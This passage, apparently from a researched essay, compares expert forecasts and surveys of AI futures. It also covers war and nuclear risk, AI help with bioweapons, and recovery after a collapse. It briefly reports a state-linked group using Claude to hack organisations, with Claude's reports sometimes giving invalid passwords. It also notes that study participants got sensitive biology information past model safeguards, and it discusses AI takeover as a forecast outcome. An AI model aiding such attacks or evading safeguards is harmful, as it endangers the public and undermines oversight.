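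Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) replied that a few gigantic wars account for most war deaths, so decades without one are weak evidence that war is declining. They examined wars over about two thousand years and found no statistical support for a decline. They estimated that wars killing at least ten million people, adjusted for population, came more than a century apart on average. If such wars happened at random, once a century on average, the chance of going 81 years without one, as the world has since 1945, would still be 44 per cent. Aaron Clauset (2018) calculated that the peace among large states would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

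Bear Braumoeller looked instead at how often countries fight when they have the opportunity. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no steady decline over two centuries, although countries used force against one another less often after the Cold War. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow very deadly. Fighting in Ethiopia and Ukraine made 2022 the deadliest year for organised violence since the Rwandan genocide in 1994.

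The fall in homicide is well established, and it shows that people can become far less violent under courts and police even if their motives do not change. But the survival of civilisation depends on avoiding the largest wars. The evidence of a decline is weakest for these wars, and no police force has authority over the states that might fight them.

### Restraint with nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, though the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

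The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war. A very high yearly risk is therefore unlikely, but we cannot tell from this record whether the risk is moderate or tiny. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long. The chance of avoiding one would have been 44 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 92 per cent at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent.

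Luck and individual judgement also helped prevent nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. A machine programmed to answer any reported attack within seconds might have started a war by following its instructions exactly.

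*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes several ways AI could make restraint harder. It could find hidden nuclear launchers, which would tempt their owner to fire them before losing them. Cyberattacks could disable the systems leaders use to command their weapons. Even if people kept the final decision, faster warfare would leave them less time to notice a mistake. But AI could also help rivals cooperate, by improving translation or designing agreements that each side could trust.

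### What studies of misuse have found

Nuclear material is much harder to obtain than a computer, so many researchers worry more about AI helping small groups with biological weapons than with nuclear ones. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence limited and contested. Researchers have since found that AI helps people a lot with work done on a computer but much less with work in the laboratory.

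The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference was not significant. People with AI did get further through the steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

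The trial does not show that AI is harmless. Because so few people succeeded, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants were given an equipped laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, so the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. But a real attacker might have more time, better training in using AI, and newer models.

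Poor advice may also have held the participants back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. These findings suggest that some of the protection was temporary, because it came from poor advice and not only from a lack of manual skill, which better models would do little to fix.

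AI already helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Almost 90 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. However, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited training planned hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the experts who graded the plans confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological attacks.

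Skilled groups may be more dangerous than beginners. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that AI may add less to what states can already do, relative to their existing abilities, but even a small gain could matter more when they have specialists and laboratories. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic reported five cases in September 2026 in which researchers tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Intent is hard to judge in such cases because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

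The evidence of actual misuse is stronger for hacking, which requires no laboratory. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though Claude's reports sometimes included invalid passwords. Cyberattacks alone seem unlikely to kill most of humanity, but they could cut off power and water or help start a war.

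### AI as a defence

The same abilities can protect people. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used AI during the Covid pandemic to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up vaccine work. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to find new medicines and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

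Designing a vaccine can take far less time than testing and producing it. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. In the meantime, the company had to test it on thousands of people and build up production. Faster design would have saved a few days at most, so defenders also need factories and trials prepared before an outbreak. Good ventilation and stocks of masks would help against many diseases, including ones nobody had foreseen.

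Defenders of computer systems can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But they have to install the fixes everywhere, and many hospitals and water utilities run old software. An attacker needs only one weakness that somebody missed, as we would expect from Persson and Savulescu's argument.

RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) recommends several layers of defence because any single one can fail. The layers Hindustan Times lists are restricting access to AI, screening orders for dangerous materials, detecting misuse, and preparing to respond. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance of getting past each of four independent barriers would get past all of them 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴). The barriers would protect less if one trick, such as posing as a legitimate researcher, worked against several of them.

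A government could go further and use AI to watch everyone. That might stop many attacks, but it would also give rulers the means to make themselves impossible to remove. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends an imaginary "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and prevents only atrocious ones. Harris would rather risk catastrophe than lose the freedom to do wrong. Both positions leave out who would decide which decisions were atrocious. Controls on a few dangerous materials and AI abilities would threaten freedom much less.

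### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Most catastrophes would leave survivors. A 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 63 per cent over 1,000 years. If one catastrophe in 50 killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would be 0.002 per cent, or about 2 per cent over 1,000 years. Even a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 820,000 alive. Baum and colleagues cite estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself ranging from 150 to 40,000, but those people would have to live close enough to have children together. They find it plausible that a series of disasters would be unlikely to kill everyone unless one of them was decisive.

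The survivors would first need food and water. City dwellers might fare worst, while subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, now among the world's poorest people, could be among the best off. Baum and colleagues think farming would probably survive or return, because people would remember it and modern crops yield much more than ancient ones. If survivors failed to restart it quickly, a changing climate could delay its return for thousands of years.

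Industry is less certain to return. It arose independently only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about why. Earlier generations would have burned the most accessible coal and oil, but survivors could use wind and water power and salvage metal from ruined cities. Baum and colleagues think survivors would be about as likely to recover industry as never to recover it, and tentatively expect later civilisations to be smaller than ours.

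Population would also take a long time to recover. Growing at 1 per cent a year, 820,000 people would need about 930 years to reach today's 8.2 billion. At 0.1 per cent, which is closer to the growth rate of early farming societies, they would need about 9,200 years.

Full automation could make recovery easier or harder. A pandemic would leave robots undamaged, so survivors might still have electricity, food and medicine without running the power stations and farms themselves. A war that destroyed the data centres and chip factories would leave survivors worse off than they would be today, because few people would know how to grow food or repair a pump after generations of relying on machines.

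## Published estimates and why they disagree

Few people who list possible futures like these six say which is most likely. Most either don't rank them or rank them by how good they would be.

### What published lists rank

Aaronson and Barak describe five possible worlds, including Futurama, where people keep using AI as a tool. In AI-Fizzle, progress soon stalls. AI-Dystopia has much the same technology as Futurama, but a tiny elite gets rich, surveillance grows, and people can no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out. In Singularia, superhuman AI systems look after people like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction. Aaronson and Barak chose not to assign probabilities to these worlds. They also point out that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, so even knowing exactly what will happen would not always settle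 which world it is.

The physicist Max Tegmark also gives no probabilities for the twelve scenarios in *Life 3.0* (2017). They include an AI that rules as a benevolent dictator, one that keeps people as a zoo keeps animals, and a surveillance state that bans research into superintelligence. Tegmark asks readers which they would prefer. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* builds five scenarios by varying how fast AI's abilities grow and whether one actor or many control its development. Each scenario can end in two ways.

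*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on LessWrong, orders twelve futures by desirability, looking 100 to 200 years ahead or more. The top future is a world where a few firms run superintelligent AI but society chooses the AI's values, and animal welfare counts too. A world without superintelligence ranks third, above one where the AI obeys only the company or government that made it. This order reflects the author's preferences, and the top future may be very unlikely. The post defines its terms more carefully than most. For example, it defines a "major catastrophe" as a disaster after which people have still not regained their present level of technology 100 years later. One reader objected that a catastrophe is an event and not a lasting state, since survivors could recover and go on to one of the other futures.

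Rankings of outcomes by likelihood are rarer. In *Zloupotreba na vidiku* ("Abuse in Sight"), Vladimir Lokner considers it most likely that superintelligence will serve elites and reinforce existing inequality. The second most likely outcome is mismanagement, in which badly chosen goals and loss of control lead to a crisis of civilisation. Worldwide cooperation that limits power and makes AI serve the common good is least likely, because it would require a political and moral transformation, and Lokner sees no sign of one. That is a fair reason to rank cooperation last if human nature does not change. But a lack of moral maturity would make both of the other outcomes more likely, so it does not explain why Lokner ranks service to elites above loss of control.

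### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, the group invited 19,874 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

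The best-known question is how likely advances in AI are to wipe people out or leave them powerless in a similarly severe and lasting way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in October 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. The mean is higher than the median because some researchers give very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

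In 2023 AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives these results from 2,704 answers.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (people soon flourish far more than now) | 10 | 23 |
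| More good than bad | 25 | 29 |
| Roughly neutral | 20 | 21 |
| More bad than good | 15 | 18 |
| Extremely bad (people die out, for instance) | 5 | 9 |

The means add up to 100 per cent, with 52 per cent for good outcomes and 27 per cent for bad ones. The medians add up to only 75 per cent because the middle respondent may be a different person for each outcome, so together they don't represent one typical researcher's forecast.

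Researchers can expect AI to turn out well and still see a serious risk of disaster. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 68 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people whose predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments were very accurate. In spring 2026 the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr published the medians in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

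| Chance that AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2030 (%) | By 2050 (%) | By 2100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Superforecasters | 0.1 | 0.88 | 2.4 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24 per cent chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. They were estimating the size of the impact, not whether it would be good.

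### Which futures the questions can tell apart

None of these questions separates all six futures.

| Question | What the answers can help with | What they leave mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| When will machines be able to do every task? | Whether human work could lose its value | Every future that follows full automation |
| Will AI cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | How likely the worst outcomes are | AI in control and destruction by human use of AI |
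| Will the long-run effect be good or bad? | The value of the future | Shared abundance and rule by kind AI systems, among others |
| Will AI kill a tenth of humanity? | The risk of mass death | Human misuse and violent AI takeover |

The question about mass death also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, but includes disasters from which people would recover. It is unclear whether a dictatorship would count under the question about disempowerment. If ten people ruled everyone else forever, most humans would have lost their power, though the species would, in a sense, still hold power.

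Two surveys came closer to estimating the chance of minority rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecast of the chance that the ten largest economies become less democratic. Democracies can decline and recover, so the forecast does not measure the chance of permanent minority rule. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how worried they were about various developments over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, roughly 70 per cent found authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These figures do not show that researchers consider minority rule more likely than AI in control, because people can worry more about a mild harm they expect than about a terrible one they doubt.

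The questions also don't specify that human nature stays fixed. Two respondents might both expect people to merge with machines, but one might count that as flourishing and the other as the end of the human species. A third might call the future extremely good because she expects medicine to end ageing. Nobody can remove these expectations from the averages, so even if every respondent were right, the figures would only roughly fit a world of unaltered people.

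### Differences in wording

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. Researchers in the December 2024 survey gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should not be 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but people may think of abstract puzzles when they read "task" and of a nurse or a carpenter when they read "occupation".

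Neither date is a forecast of when people will lose their jobs. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore any advantage of being human, such as in serving on a jury. A respondent who expected customers to always insist on human waiters could therefore still answer 2042.

Definitions of "AGI" vary just as much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times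 the cost of a person. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050.

Estimates of doom also often refer to different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that what counts as "doom" depends on who is judging. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction, while Amodei has given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei might be less worried about extinction than Hinton, because his phrase covers much more than extinction.

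Some definitions of catastrophe are broad enough to include events far smaller than the end of civilisation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, which is less than a thousandth of annual world output.

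Survey organisers can misread their own questions. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description, and the institute corrected the mistake. The chance of rapid progress and the predicted share can differ widely. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would put the chance at zero and the share at 25 per cent.

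### Time horizons

A longer period leaves more time for something to go wrong. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2100. Their medians imply a risk of about 0.06 per cent a year between 2050 and 2100. If that risk never changed, it would add up to about 46 per cent over a thousand years, though the experts may well expect it to fall. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent covered a shorter period, ending in 2070.

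Forecasters who disagree about the risk from AI this century can be closer to agreement about the risk over a longer period. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either estimate. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harm over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group gave 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. The sceptics apparently doubted that disaster would come soon or be irreversible more than they doubted that AI could do terrible harm.

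### Who answers

About 51 per cent of those who answered AI Impacts' questions about extinction or disempowerment in December 2024 put the chance at 10 per cent or more. That is roughly 760 people, or 4 per cent of those invited. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about it, so the results may overstate worry in the field. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

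Selection can have a large effect on survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the same question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. People who come to hear about a danger tend to believe in it already. But the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

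Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented among them.

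Superforecasters consider a catastrophe by 2100 about half as likely as experts do. They have better records of predicting elections and wars a few months ahead, but nobody has a record of forecasting unprecedented events decades away. AI researchers understand the technology better, but that does not make them experts on how armies or voters will use it.

### Different views of AI progress

Much of the disagreement about outcomes comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. When the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel to assume rapid AI progress, experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. So a sceptic may accept most of the argument that highly capable AI is dangerous and doubt only that it is coming soon.

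Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they may also have joined because they expected fast progress. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The group most often raised concerns about concentration of power and progress hidden from the public, rather than AI systems rebelling.

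Recent expert forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. This is a reason to take dates for AGI earlier than 2050 seriously, although one software benchmark does not show that 2050 is too late.

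In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if discussion led them all to agree.

### A probability tree

Since no survey separates the six futures, one way to compare them is to ask a series of narrower questions and multiply the answers. The numbers here are invented to show how the method works. Imagine the world at some fixed date, say two hundred years from now, and let

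- *d* = 10 per cent be the chance that people have destroyed civilisation with AI
- *f* = 80 per cent be the chance of full automation, if they have not
- *h* = 60 per cent be the chance that people control the machines, if there is full automation
- *b* = 50 per cent be the chance that power is broadly held, if people are in control.

The chance that human work keeps its value is then (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*), or 18 per cent. The chance that AI is in control is (1 − *d*)*f*(1 − *h*), or 28.8 per cent. The chance of shared abundance is (1 − *d*)*fhb*, or 21.6 per cent. The combined chance of concentrated ownership and minority rule is (1 − *d*)*fh*(1 − *b*), which is also 21.6 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

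| Inputs | Destruction (%) | Human work lasts (%) | AI in control (%) | Shared abundance (%) | Concentrated ownership or minority rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 18 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Human control 90% | 10 | 18 | 7.2 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Full automation 70% | 10 | 27 | 25.2 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Power broadly held 25% | 10 | 18 | 28.8 | 10.8 | 32.4 |
| Destruction 30% | 30 | 14 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

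A different future, or pair of futures, ranks first in each row, and some of the input changes needed to alter the ranking are small. If the other inputs stay as above, AI in control ranks first only while the chance of human control is below two-thirds. Lasting human work moves into first place if the chance of full automation falls below about 71 per cent, and destruction does if the chance of destruction rises above about 24 per cent. The order of the last two columns depends only on whether *b* is above or below one half. People will judge that differently depending on whether they think the gains from past technologies spread by themselves, spread only when workers could bargain for them, or are a poor guide to full automation.

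The surveys are of little use for estimating these inputs. AI Impacts' dates are relevant to *f*, but they concern what machines could do, not what people will let them do. The panel's forecast of mass death is relevant to *d*, but it includes killing by AI systems that nobody controls, and civilisation would probably survive a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. The inputs *h* and *b* determine who holds power after full automation, and none of the survey questions isolates either one.

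The tree also simplifies by treating broadly held power as the same thing as shared abundance, although Kuwait's citizens live comfortably with little political power. If kind AI systems fed everyone, the tree would count that as AI in control, even though many people would call it abundance. Each input, like Carlsmith's premises, is also conditional on the earlier answers. If full automation came only after a desperate arms race, for example, the chance that people keep control should be lower than in a calmer world.

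The choice of categories can change a ranking even when beliefs stay the same. In the first row, AI in control comes first with 28.8 per cent. If half of that is violent takeover and half is gradual disempowerment, listing them separately gives each 14.4 per cent and puts both below lasting human work. Splitting concentrated ownership and minority rule into equal parts would give each 10.8 per cent, barely more than destruction. Merging categories has the opposite effect. AI in control and destruction, which AI Impacts combines in its question about extinction and disempowerment, total 38.8 per cent. The outcomes in which a fully automated world leaves most people without power total 50.4 per cent, so a pessimist could say this is more likely than not, while an optimist could use the same numbers to say that people are more likely to control a fully automated economy (43.2 per cent) than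 to lose it to AI (28.8 per cent).

Readers of long lists may also be tempted to treat every entry as equally likely. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* lists twelve futures, and in five of them an AI has taken over, ranging from one that benefits people to one that sets out to make them suffer. Someone who gave all twelve the same chance would put AI takeover at 42 per cent. If she did the same with the six futures compared here, she would put AI in control at 17 per cent, without having learned anything new about AI.
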